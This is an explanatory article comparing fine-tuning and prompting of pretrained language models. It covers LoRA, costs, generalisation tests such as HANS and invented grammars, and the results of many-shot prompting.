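# Fine-tuning versus prompting in pretrained language models: when each works and where it fails

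## What prompting and fine-tuning do to a pretrained model

Fine-tuning and prompting are the two usual ways of adapting a pretrained language model to a task. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and adds instructions, worked examples or both to the text the model receives. Either method can use the same labelled examples. The choice affects cost, accuracy and how the model handles later cases that differ from the examples.

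### Pretraining

Both methods are forms of transfer learning, in which a model trained on plentiful data becomes the starting point for a task with little data. Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2024) call this the standard paradigm in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*. The plentiful data is ordinary text, which needs no human labels because the model learns to predict the next word, and that word is already in the text.

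Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. Pretraining repeats this many times: OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, was trained on 300 billion tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, list its data mixture, meaning the kinds of text and the share of each. The rounded shares were 60% filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive, 22% from a second, more selective web collection, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. They set these shares by judged quality rather than size, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl pages. A model's pretraining distribution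 is a broader term for the range and relative frequency of the texts or tasks in its pretraining data.

GPT-3 was pretrained largely on web text, which includes letters of complaint, forum threads under topic headings, and lists in which items alternate with categories. Predicting such text well requires tracking topics and patterns. Prompting and fine-tuning both use this ability to adapt the model to tasks it was not specifically pretrained to do, such as sorting complaints.

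### Sorting messages with a prompt

Suppose an online shop wants to sort customer messages into three classes, billing, delivery and fault, and an employee has labelled 16 old messages. A new one arrives. A zero-shot prompt, which has an instruction but no worked examples, might look like this:

```
Sort the customer message into one class: billing, delivery or fault.
Message: You charged my card twice for the same kettle.
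Class:
```

As with any text, the model gives each token a probability of coming next. Suppose it gives 0.31 to "billing", 0.04 to "fault" and 0.02 to "delivery". The other 0.63 is spread over thousands of other tokens, such as a line break, "payment", or "Billing" with a capital letter. The shop's program ignores those, compares the three label words and picks "billing", which has 84% of their combined probability. That combined probability, 0.37, is a measure of coverage, which is how much probability the pretrained model already gives to the outputs the task needs.

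A few-shot prompt adds demonstrations, which are worked examples with their correct outputs:

```
Sort the customer message into one class: billing, delivery or fault.
Message: The kettle arrived with a cracked lid.
Class: fault
Message: It is Friday and the courier still has my parcel.
Class: delivery
[fourteen more in the same form]
Message: You charged my card twice for the same kettle.
Class:
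```

*A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) states the rule formally. Let x be the new message, Y the set of candidate labels, and C the context, made up of an optional instruction and k demonstrations. The prediction is the label y in Y with the highest score given C and x, and in the simplest version the score is the probability of the label word. The model's weights are the same for both prompts, but after sixteen lines in which a lower-case label follows "Class:", a capable model will put nearly all its probability on the three label words and, if the demonstrations have conveyed the shop's rule, most of it on the right one. This improvement is called in-context learning. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task this way or recognises one that it met in pretraining.

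Choosing an answer by comparing label probabilities can favor short or common labels. If the shop renames its third class "technical fault", the probability of that label becomes a product of two or more numbers below one, so the label tends to lose just because it is longer. Brown and colleagues therefore compared the average likelihood per token on most multiple-choice tasks. On three datasets they instead divided each answer's probability by the probability of the same answer after a bare "Answer:", which corrects for how common the phrase is. Dong and colleagues describe another method, which scores each label by the probability of the message given that label. People who use a chat assistant mostly read the word the model writes instead of comparing probabilities.

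Dong and colleagues report that accuracy is also sensitive to the prompt's template, the selection of demonstrations and their order. Sixteen demonstrations can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Prompt optimisation, an automatic search for wording that scores better on labelled examples, addresses part of the problem. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, which typically left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Later models accept far longer inputs, which makes many-shot prompting, with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, possible.

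### Sorting messages by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses the same sixteen pairs as training data. It needs a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, and the usual one is cross-entropy. In the form that Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, give, it reads

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the input, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the correct output, and p is the probability that the model gives to each of them in turn. It is the pretraining loss over again, except that only the tokens of the answer count. For a label of one token it reduces to −log p(label). With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.31 on the right label costs 1.17, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.02 costs 3.91, so confident mistakes dominate the total.

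In one training step, the program takes a batch of examples, say eight of the sixteen, runs them through the model and averages their losses. It then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which lists, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. For the kettle message, the step pushes the score of "billing" up with a strength of 0.69, which is one minus its current probability, and pushes every other token down in proportion to its probability. Of the downward push, 0.63 falls on the stray continuations and only 0.06 on the two wrong labels, so early training on an example like this mostly teaches the form of the answer.

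An older design also changes the model's output. BERT, a 2018 Google model, fills in missing words rather than continuing a text. The paper that introduced it, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), adapted it to classification by adding a new output layer with one row of weights per class. With three classes, the smaller of the paper's two models gets 2,304 new weights, which are trained together with its 110 million pretrained ones. The shop could call its classes 1, 2 and 3 without affecting the result, because this design doesn't use the class names, whereas a model that answers in words has already learned something about what "billing" means.

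Whoever fine-tunes a model has to choose the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and the number of passes over the examples. Devlin and colleagues tried four learning rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005, made three passes in batches of 32, and for each task kept the rate that did best on a development set of labelled examples held out from training. Their larger model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they repeated the run several times, with the data in a different order and different starting values for the new layer, and kept the best run.

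That procedure requires enough labeled examples to set some aside. If the shop holds out four of its sixteen messages, accuracy on them can take only five values, and a single lucky guess raises it by 25 points. Because of this difficulty, Liu and colleagues fixed one recipe in advance for every task, with 1,000 steps of eight examples each. On their datasets, which had between 20 and 70 training examples, this meant between 114 and 400 passes, compared with three for BERT. The recipe is less risky than it sounds, because it trains only a very small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, but it shows that "a few passes" is not a universal rule.

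With more passes, the model may overfit, meaning that it memorises the training examples and gets worse on new ones. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company's service saves a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model, at the end of each pass, so a developer can return to an earlier copy if the last one has overfitted. The guide sets the minimum at ten examples and recommends starting with 50, so sixteen is allowed but well below the recommended number. Szep and colleagues warn that careless training on little data can also cause forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before.

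### LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes them all and trains a small addition. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from the fact that most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Where the original model computes W₀x, the adapted one computes

W₀x + BAx

with W₀ frozen. The matrix A compresses the input x to a handful of numbers, r of them, and B expands those back to full size. The number r is the rank. It limits the change to a sum of r simple patterns, each of which responds to one direction in the input and adds one direction to the output. B starts at zero, so before the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

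LoRA trains far fewer numbers than a full update does. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B each have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 entries, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the original. In general, the count is the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023), while a full update needs their product. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix per layer, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes because the training program no longer had to keep running averages for each frozen weight.

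*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments on Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning, but fell behind once a dataset outgrew the capacity of the added matrices. The shop's sixteen labels, each with three possible values, carry only about 25 bits of information, so they are very unlikely to reach that limit. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, the part of the network that moves information between positions in the text. Thinking Machines got clearly better results by adapting all layers, even when the number of trained weights was about equal. LoRA also needs a learning rate roughly ten times higher than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA primer* warns that people often carry over the old rate by mistake,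 which makes fine-tuning look worse than it is in comparisons.

There is less agreement on how the best learning rate depends on the rank, r. In experiments by Thinking Machines, which divide the added term by r, the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) describes the best rate as shifting whenever the rank changes, and offers formulas to predict the shift.

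### Where the costs fall

Prompting takes no computation in advance, but the model has to process the demonstrations along with each new message. Liu and colleagues estimate that a prediction with k demonstrations takes about k + 1 times as much computation as one from the message alone, which is about 17 times as much for the shop's 16 demonstrations. Fine-tuning takes computation before the model is used, about three times as much for each training token as processing that token in use. Afterwards, the model can process each message without demonstrations.

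If every message is 40 tokens long, the sixteen demonstrations add 640 tokens to each request. Fine-tuning on the same sixteen messages for three passes uses 1,920 training tokens, which take as much computation as 5,760 tokens of ordinary use. Leaving the demonstrations out of each request saves that much after nine messages, or after 1,500 messages with Liu and colleagues' recipe of 1,000 training steps. Even the longer recipe is inexpensive. In 2022 they fine-tuned a model with 11 billion weights in half an hour on one processor for about two dollars.

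The demonstrations stay the same from one request to the next, so a provider can cache the intermediate results for them and reuse them. OpenAI discounts such repeated input by up to 95%. At the full discount, and if price is proportional to computation, the two thresholds rise from nine and 1,500 messages to 180 and 30,000. However, the cached results take up memory, which Liu and colleagues calculate at over 144 gigabytes for 32 long demonstrations on GPT-3.

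Fine-tuning requires more than the computation for a single training run, because each learning rate the shop tries takes another run. A fully fine-tuned model is also a complete second model to store. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up 35 terabytes, but only 354 gigabytes with LoRA. After training, the operator can either add BA into W₀, so that LoRA adds no delay in use, or keep the additions separate. Current serving software keeps them separate and runs many of them on one copy of the base model. Changing the prompt to add a fourth class takes a minute, while fine-tuning for it requires new labels and another training run.

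### From BERT to instruction-following models

In 2018, BERT and OpenAI's first GPT established the pattern of pretraining one model and then fine-tuning a separate copy for each task, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In 2019, OpenAI tried GPT-2 on tasks through text completion alone. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with over a hundred times as many weights, and Brown and colleagues tested it on more than two dozen datasets without updating its weights. Google researchers then combined fine-tuning with prompting by fine-tuning a 137-billion-weight model on over 60 datasets phrased as instructions. They called the result FLAN; as Dong and colleagues recount, this training improved its response to both zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and later projects used more than 1,000 tasks. Today's assistants have all been trained this way, so a person who "only prompts" one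 of them still relies on fine-tuning by its developer. OpenAI, the largest provider, closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027, though existing fine-tuned models will run until their base models are retired. Anyone with the hardware can still fine-tune models whose weights are public.

### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

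Test cases are out of distribution when they come from a different source than the training data. A fine-tuned model has been trained on both pretraining and fine-tuning data, so the term is ambiguous unless we specify which we mean. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers, treats a mismatch between fine-tuning and test data separately from one between pretraining and test data. Suppose the shop's sixteen messages are all in English and all about kitchen goods. A Spanish message about a lamp is outside the fine-tuning set, but any large model's pretraining data includes plenty of Spanish and plenty of text about lamps. A message in a stock code that the shop's warehouse invented last month is outside both. Evidence that fine-tuned models fail on the lamp message is therefore little help in judging whether language models can handle the stock code,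 though arguments about "generalisation" often confuse the two questions.

The pretraining sense is much harder to test, because outsiders seldom know what the pretraining data contained. In many of the experiments the review covers, researchers assumed a mismatch without checking it, mostly when they tested a pretrained model directly. GPT-3's developers, Brown and colleagues, tried to remove benchmark questions from its training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a model can look robust merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data. One solution is to train a small model from scratch on known text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then adds typos to the test stories, so the typos are new to the model.

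There is a further distinction, between a change of inputs and a change of task. The review writes the probability of a message x together with its label y as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor, p(x), describes which messages arrive, and the second, p(y | x), describes which label is right for a given message. When customers start to write in slang, p(x) changes but the shop's labeling rule stays the same. When the manager moves refunds for lost parcels from delivery to billing, p(y | x) changes, so the correct label for "My parcel never came and I want my money back" changes from "delivery" to "billing". A model fine-tuned on the old labels will keep answering "delivery" until the shop relabels the data and retrains the model, unless an instruction in the input overrides what it learned.

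A prompt can state the new rule in a sentence. Since that sentence is part of the input, the change of task becomes a change of input. According to the review, this is how prompting handles such changes without further training. It works only to the extent that the model follows a stated rule that departs from what its pretraining made likely. Examples alone are a weaker guide. If every billing message among the sixteen examples happens to mention a card, those messages fit the rule "card means billing" as well as they fit the shop's own rule, whether they are in a prompt or a training set.

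## Matched comparisons with the same model and the same examples

By 2022, several researchers had reported that prompted models do better than fine-tuned ones on test cases that differ from the examples they were given. The usual explanation was that a fine-tuned model learns shortcuts, such as the shop's accidental "card means billing" pattern, which fit the training examples but fail elsewhere. Prompting seemed less likely to instill such a pattern because it doesn't change the model's weights.

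Most of this evidence came from comparisons between different models, though. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that compared GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, to RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 350 million. GPT-3 was given a few examples in its prompt, while RoBERTa was trained on full datasets. A second study, on question answering, found little benefit from fine-tuning larger models, but its largest had only 1.5 billion weights. Nobody could tell from such evidence whether the advantage came from prompting or from size.

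### Sixteen examples on OPT models

Mosbach and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting on the same models, seven sizes of Meta's OPT from 125 million to 30 billion weights, all pretrained on the same data. For each size, they drew ten different samples of 16 labelled examples. Fine-tuning made 40 passes over each sample, and prompting used the 16 examples as demonstrations. With both methods, the model chose between "Yes" and "No", and its answer counted as correct if it gave the right word the higher probability.

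The main task was natural language inference, which asks whether a second sentence follows from a first. The examples came from two standard datasets, MNLI and RTE. Mosbach and colleagues then tested each model on ordinary items from the same dataset and on HANS, a dataset built to expose models that judge by word overlap. In the part of HANS they used, the second sentence consists of words from the first. For example:

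```
First sentence:  The judge who thanked the baker laughed.
Second sentence: The judge thanked the baker.    (follows)
Second sentence: The baker thanked the judge.    (does not follow)
```

A model that answers "Yes" whenever the words overlap gets the first pair right and the second wrong. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the HANS pairs, so this model scores 50%, the same as guessing. The correct rule is the same in MNLI, RTE and HANS, so HANS tests a change in the inputs, p(x), rather than the task. HANS pairs fall outside the fine-tuning examples, but they are written in plain English, which is not foreign to a model's pretraining data.

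The table shows fine-tuning's average lead over prompting on HANS, in percentage points, for models of equal size. The lead depends on whether, from each fine-tuning run, the researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on ordinary items or the one that did best on HANS.

| Weights | RTE, checkpoint chosen on RTE | RTE, checkpoint chosen on HANS | MNLI, checkpoint chosen on MNLI | MNLI, checkpoint chosen on HANS |
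|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +3 | +1 | +5 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +11 | +1 | +4 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

With RTE examples and checkpoints chosen on RTE, fine-tuning led prompting by 12 points at 6.7 billion weights, and the two methods were about level at 30 billion. In the same experiment, the prompted 30-billion model beat the fine-tuned 125-million one by 11 points. This reproduces the older claim that prompting does better, which came from studies with the same kind of mismatch in model size.

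These are differences between fairly weak results. The prompted 30-billion-weight model averaged 60.5% on HANS with RTE examples and 56.7% with MNLI examples. With MNLI examples, only four of the ten samples produced a model that did well on HANS, and no smaller prompted model did well. With RTE examples, going from 13 to 30 billion weights raised the HANS score by about 7 points for prompting and lowered it by about 5 for fine-tuning. The experiment didn't include larger models, so the results don't show which method would lead in a much larger one.

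Choosing checkpoints by HANS score makes fine-tuning look better on HANS, and the effect is largest at 30 billion weights, where it turns a tie with prompting into a lead of 6 to 10 points. On MNLI's own test items, however, it widens the prompted 30-billion-weight model's lead over the fine-tuned one from 6 points to 10. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that at this size fine-tuning does better on both ordinary items and HANS. Their averages support the claim about HANS only when checkpoints are chosen by HANS score, and their MNLI averages contradict the claim about ordinary items.

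Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is unrealistic, because someone with 16 labelled examples would not normally have a large labelled copy of the harder test. They therefore checked how few items would be enough. In three training runs of the 13-billion-parameter model on 128 examples, accuracy on 50 random HANS items had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the whole set, so 50 items were enough to pick a good checkpoint. This makes the method practical for anyone who knows in advance what kind of unusual case to expect. But 50 labelled items are still about three times as many as the 16 training examples. There was no similar selection for the prompted models, which used one fixed template throughout, although the choice of template had a large effect on their results. Even the checkpoints "chosen on RTE" relied on RTE's full validation set.

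The third dataset, QQP, produced no usable comparison. It contains pairs of questions from Quora, and the task is to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. Always giving the more common answer scores 63.2%. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat that, and the prompted 30-billion-parameter model averaged 42.0%. GPT-3 had reached 83.5% on QQP with prompting in earlier work, so Mosbach and colleagues suspect that OPT was too small for the task.

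Other parts of the experiment make it less likely that the RTE result was an accident of one set-up. LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning. With Pythia, a second family of models, fine-tuning led on HANS by 8 points at 6.9 billion weights and by 6 points at 12 billion. When the training set grew from 16 to 128 examples, the larger fine-tuned models improved on HANS, while the smallest got better on ordinary items but stayed near 50% on HANS. The earlier researchers had seen this last pattern in small models and attributed it to fine-tuning in general. Results still varied a great deal from one sample of examples to the next, and in some runs HANS accuracy jumped abruptly mid-training, after about 75 steps.

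### Invented grammars

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, set three conditions for a fair comparison. The task needs exact boundaries and should not depend on an instruction that different models may interpret differently. Both methods should get the same examples and run at their own best settings. The score has to mean the same thing for both. Many earlier comparisons fail these standards, including some that favoured prompting. Ghosh and colleagues point to one that fine-tuned for a single pass through the training examples and another that used two to five passes. In their own experiments, the typical best stopping point ranged from about 7 passes for one model family to 37 for another.

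Their task is to learn an invented language from sample strings. A grammar defines the language exactly, and no model can have met its strings in pretraining. This is a fragment of one of their grammars:

```
A14 → A11 A10 A12   or   A10 A11 A12
A10 → 3 1           or   1 2 3
A11 → 6 5           or   6 4 5
A12 → 9 8 7         or   8 7
```

The fragment produces a string by starting with A14 and replacing each symbol with one of its two options, chosen at random, until only digits remain. For example, choosing the second option for A14, then 3 1, 6 4 5 and 8 7, gives 3 1 6 4 5 8 7. The fragment can produce 16 strings. The complete grammar has two more layers above it, and even its shorter strings involve 23 such choices, which allows more than eight million of them, so memorising the examples is no use.

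Ghosh and colleagues gave each model between 1 and 1,024 strings, with no explanation of what they were. They either fine-tuned the model on the strings for up to 50 passes or put the strings in its context, separated by semicolons. They then compared the loss on new valid strings with the loss on invalid versions made by adding, deleting or replacing one token. Changing the 4 in the example to a 5 gives 3 1 6 5 5 8 7, which the fragment can't produce, but deleting the 4 gives 3 1 6 5 8 7, which it can. Because an edit can leave a string valid, they ran every altered string through a parser to confirm that it was invalid.

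The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a lower loss, and so a higher probability per token, than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Loss on valid strings alone would be misleading, because training the model on digits in roughly the right order also lowers the loss on nearly valid strings. It also depends on how much probability the model initially assigned to such strings.

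They tested 18 models from six developers' families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. After fine-tuning on about 512 strings, every one of them passed an AUC of 0.99, whatever its size. Prompting varied far more. To include models with short contexts, Ghosh and colleagues compared prompting at up to 32 strings, where the family averages were:

| Family | Qwen | Mistral | Llama 2 | Gemma | OPT | Pythia | Llama 3 |
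|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC with prompting | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The figure of 0.99 comes from sixteen times as many examples, so it can't be fairly compared with the results in this table. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning still beat prompting in most models, and its lead grew with the number of strings, but prompting came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Newer or larger models were not reliably better at learning from the prompt. For example, Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model beat its 12-billion-parameter one.

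In the table, OPT and Pythia, the two families that Mosbach and colleagues used in the 2023 experiment, are among the three that learned least from their prompts. Comparing the two methods within the same model is fair for that model, but if the model learns poorly from prompts, the result will favour fine-tuning more than it would in a model of equal size that learns better from them.

The variation is partly due to the tokens themselves. Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same grammars with digits, with Latin letters and with tokens that rarely appeared in the models' pretraining data. Fine-tuning worked with all three, but prompting did worst with the rare tokens. Prompting relies on what the model learned about each token in pretraining, while fine-tuning can change it.

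Next, they tested whether what the models had learned would carry over to altered grammars. The first alteration changes 1 2 3 to 1 3 2. The second also changes 6 5 to 5 6, and so on up to five changed rules. Fine-tuning no longer had an advantage. Both methods did well only on the grammar with one changed rule, and about equally badly on the others.

This result is compatible with the HANS result because HANS keeps the rule and changes the sentences, while an altered grammar changes the rule itself, and the models saw no examples of the new one. A model that has learned the original grammar perfectly should assign 1 3 2 a low probability, so failure on distant grammars is partly a sign that the model learned the original. In practice, someone whose rule had changed would put new examples in the prompt or train on them, and this experiment tests neither.

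Ghosh and colleagues say that Mosbach and colleagues only partly met the first two conditions and failed the third, because measures such as loss and accuracy are not comparable between a model with new weights and one with a long prompt. The argument is convincing for loss but weaker for accuracy as Mosbach and colleagues measured it, which was by checking whether the right label word got a higher probability than the wrong one. This also compares a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same input. Ghosh and colleagues' own test on MNLI is almost the same, checking whether the right label has a lower loss than a wrong one.

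In that rerun on MNLI, fine-tuning beat prompting on test pairs from both the same genres as the examples and other genres. Ghosh and colleagues take the contrast with their grammar results as a sign that natural-language datasets separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution cases poorly. They also suspect that MNLI was in the pretraining data of Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored far above the other models. Another explanation is that changing the genre, like switching to HANS, doesn't change the labelling rule. Ghosh and colleagues did not test on HANS, so the finding about word overlap still depends on the 2023 experiment.

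The grammar study tested only one class of grammars, models of at most 13 billion weights, and full fine-tuning. It did not test LoRA or instruction-trained models. The researchers did not search widely over learning rates, and they gave both methods the same number of examples but not the same amount of computation. They expect the result to hold for larger models because fine-tuning, like prompting, improves with size. Their data give little support for this, since fine-tuned models of every size already scored near the maximum. If only prompting has room to improve, larger models could close the gap.

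### Hundreds and thousands of demonstrations

OPT accepts 2,048 tokens, and 32 RTE examples exceed that. In 2023, prompts therefore could not fit more examples at about the point where fine-tuning was starting to benefit from more data. Longer contexts have since removed this limit. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods with up to about 2,000 demonstrations, using versions of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 that accept up to 80,000 tokens. It also mentions a 2024 study by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, who found that many-shot prompting improved Google's Gemini 1.5 on both classification and generation.

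Bertsch and colleagues used five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average. On Banking-77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 classes, the original Llama 2 with a 4,000-token context reached 56.4%, and the 80,000-token version 88.1%.

With small training sets, prompting generally beat LoRA on the same model, and on most datasets LoRA never matched it, even with more examples than the prompt contained. Full fine-tuning did best on most datasets, but only with far more examples than would fit in the context. On the dataset with 151 labels, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting when given the same number of examples.

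This is nearly the reverse of what Mosbach and colleagues found with 16 examples and two labels, and the number of labels probably explains much of the difference. Sixteen examples can't cover 77 classes. The prompt gives the model the names of the classes in its examples, and Bertsch and colleagues restricted the prompted model's answers to valid labels. They gave the fine-tuned model a separate output layer with one score per class, as in BERT, although they set its starting values from the label words. Classifiers of this kind need data for each class. The break-even point, the number of labelled examples at which fine-tuning starts to win, can therefore differ greatly between two tasks on the same model.

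Bertsch and colleagues write that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may still be preferable to prompting with 1,000 if accuracy is similar and efficient inference is the priority.

To see how the long prompts work, they also restricted the model's attention so that each demonstration could draw only on a block of nearby demonstrations, while the test message could draw on all of them. Blocks of 50 demonstrations were enough to recover 95% of normal performance on Banking-77. The model therefore seems to gain mostly from finding relevant demonstrations when it answers, and much less from combining all of them into a general rule. It still needs to read some demonstrations together, since blocks of fewer than ten brought accuracy close to zero.

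Choosing similar demonstrations for each question improves results, as would be expected if the model is looking up similar cases. On Banking-77, using a standard keyword search to pick the most similar demonstrations brought the original 4,000-token model to 93.2%, above the long-context version with random examples. The search could draw on the full training set of 10,003 questions, so this approach still needed plenty of labelled data. Its advantage over random selection fell from 51.5 points with one demonstration to 4.9 points with 1,500, when a random set is large enough to contain similar examples.

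Order also matters less in long prompts. Shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. But grouping the demonstrations by class, as would happen if someone copied them from a spreadsheet sorted by class, lowered accuracy by 25.7 points on the dataset with 151 labels when the prompt contained 1,169 demonstrations.

### When more demonstrations stop helping

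The gains from adding demonstrations eventually level off. Bertsch and colleagues saw almost no harm from extra demonstrations on their own tasks, but two of the strongest models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, levelled off early on the 151-label dataset. Part of their gain came from learning which labels were valid. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 reached a plateau on Banking-77 at 50 to 70 examples per class, or 3,850 to 5,390 demonstrations. Reordering the demonstrations still changed accuracy by 2 to 3%. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 did better than the smaller model at first, but its accuracy dropped at the largest number of demonstrations. Most of their evidence comes from Banking-77.

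Ghosh and colleagues looked for the same limit with invented grammars, where stored knowledge can't help. They gave two models with 128,000-token contexts up to 1,536 strings, about 77,000 tokens. The loss on new strings fell until it matched the loss on strings already in the prompt, and more examples didn't lower it further. Near the end of that range, both losses rose. Machine translation into languages with little training data shows a similar pattern. According to *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), gains began to level off between about 16,000 and 65,000 tokens of demonstrations in models that accept a million, and quality fell as the prompt approached that limit.

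Some models decline much sooner. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models sort software requirements into those that describe what a program does and those that describe qualities such as security or speed. On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o and three other models peaked at roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly got worse. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral-7B kept improving up to the largest number tried. Each prompt used the examples most similar to the requirement being sorted, so each added example was less relevant than those before it, which may explain part of the decline. The results on Banking-77 fit this explanation. When Upasani and colleagues selected examples by similarity, accuracy was high with 77 examples and fell as they added more, whereas with random selection it improved more steadily.

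For the short prompts that most people write, the best number of examples depends on the model. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small models on MNLI and two similar datasets, using ten random sets of examples. Llama 3.1 8B did best with one example on all three datasets, and Gemma 2 9B did best with 10 or 15. On MNLI, Phi-4-mini gave nearly every pair the same label when it had few examples, but matched Gemma when it had 15. When the prompt had only one example, that example's label made a significant difference in several models, which usually did better if its second sentence followed from the first. A comparison fixed at 16 examples therefore tests some models near their best number and others well past it.

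Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) tested many tasks in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* and found that more demonstrations helped with classification and summarisation but had no clear effect on translation and reasoning. On tasks that required understanding all the examples, not just finding the closest one, many models lost a lot of accuracy at only 16,000 tokens.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that whether more reasoning demonstrations help depends on the type of model. The prompts contained up to 128 mathematics problems or detective stories with the reasoning written out. As the number of demonstrations grew, models that answer directly, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, became unstable and often got worse, while models trained to reason before answering improved. Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% on geometry with 16 demonstrations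 and 73.1% with 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning with the larger set. With its reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 demonstrations.

Two findings from classification reversed in these experiments. The order of the demonstrations mattered more as their number rose, and the most similar problems were worse demonstrations than random or even dissimilar ones. Chung and colleagues explain that two geometry questions can look alike but need different methods, so a close match may lead the model to the wrong procedure. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which replacing random demonstrations with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5% in settings where demonstrations were already doing worse than a plain request to reason step by step. Prompt length also contributed, with accuracy first rising as the prompts grew and then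 falling below that of a prompt with no demonstrations.

Many-shot prompting has removed the old limit on the number of examples, and for tasks with many labels it can match or beat fine-tuning on the same data. But using every available example is not always best, so a fair comparison has to tune the number, selection and order of the demonstrations, just as it tunes the learning rate and number of passes for fine-tuning.

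### Fine-tuning with demonstrations in the context

The two methods can also be combined. Suppose an employee corrects a mistake made by the shop's fine-tuned model. The shop could add the corrected message to the prompt as a demonstration whenever a similar message arrives, instead of training the model again. This works only if the fine-tuned model still uses demonstrations, and *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning weakens this ability. When the prompt contained a close match to the test sentence, a translation model did worse after ordinary fine-tuning than before it.

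An obvious remedy is to put demonstrations in the training inputs too. The loss for one example changes from −log p(y | x) to

−log p(y | C, x)

where C is a set of other labelled examples. Most researchers had picked C at random and treated the choice as a detail. Malu and colleagues show that it largely determines what the model learns. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion weights on translation from English into four languages, on writing database queries and on turning requests in three languages into a formal notation. Then they measured accuracy separately for prompts with distant, moderately similar and very similar demonstrations.

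The model trained with random demonstrations learned to ignore them because they almost never helped with the current example, so training rewarded it for storing the task in its weights. Its translation accuracy barely changed with the relevance of the prompt, and when a close match was available, its accuracy was lower than even that of ordinary fine-tuning. The model trained with the most similar demonstrations used close matches well but was the weakest of the fine-tuned versions when there were none. It was also more likely to copy an answer from the prompt, whether or not the answer fitted. The copying test used deliberately mismatched questions and answers, which no real prompt would contain, so it shows that the model tends to copy but doesn't measure how often it would do so in use.

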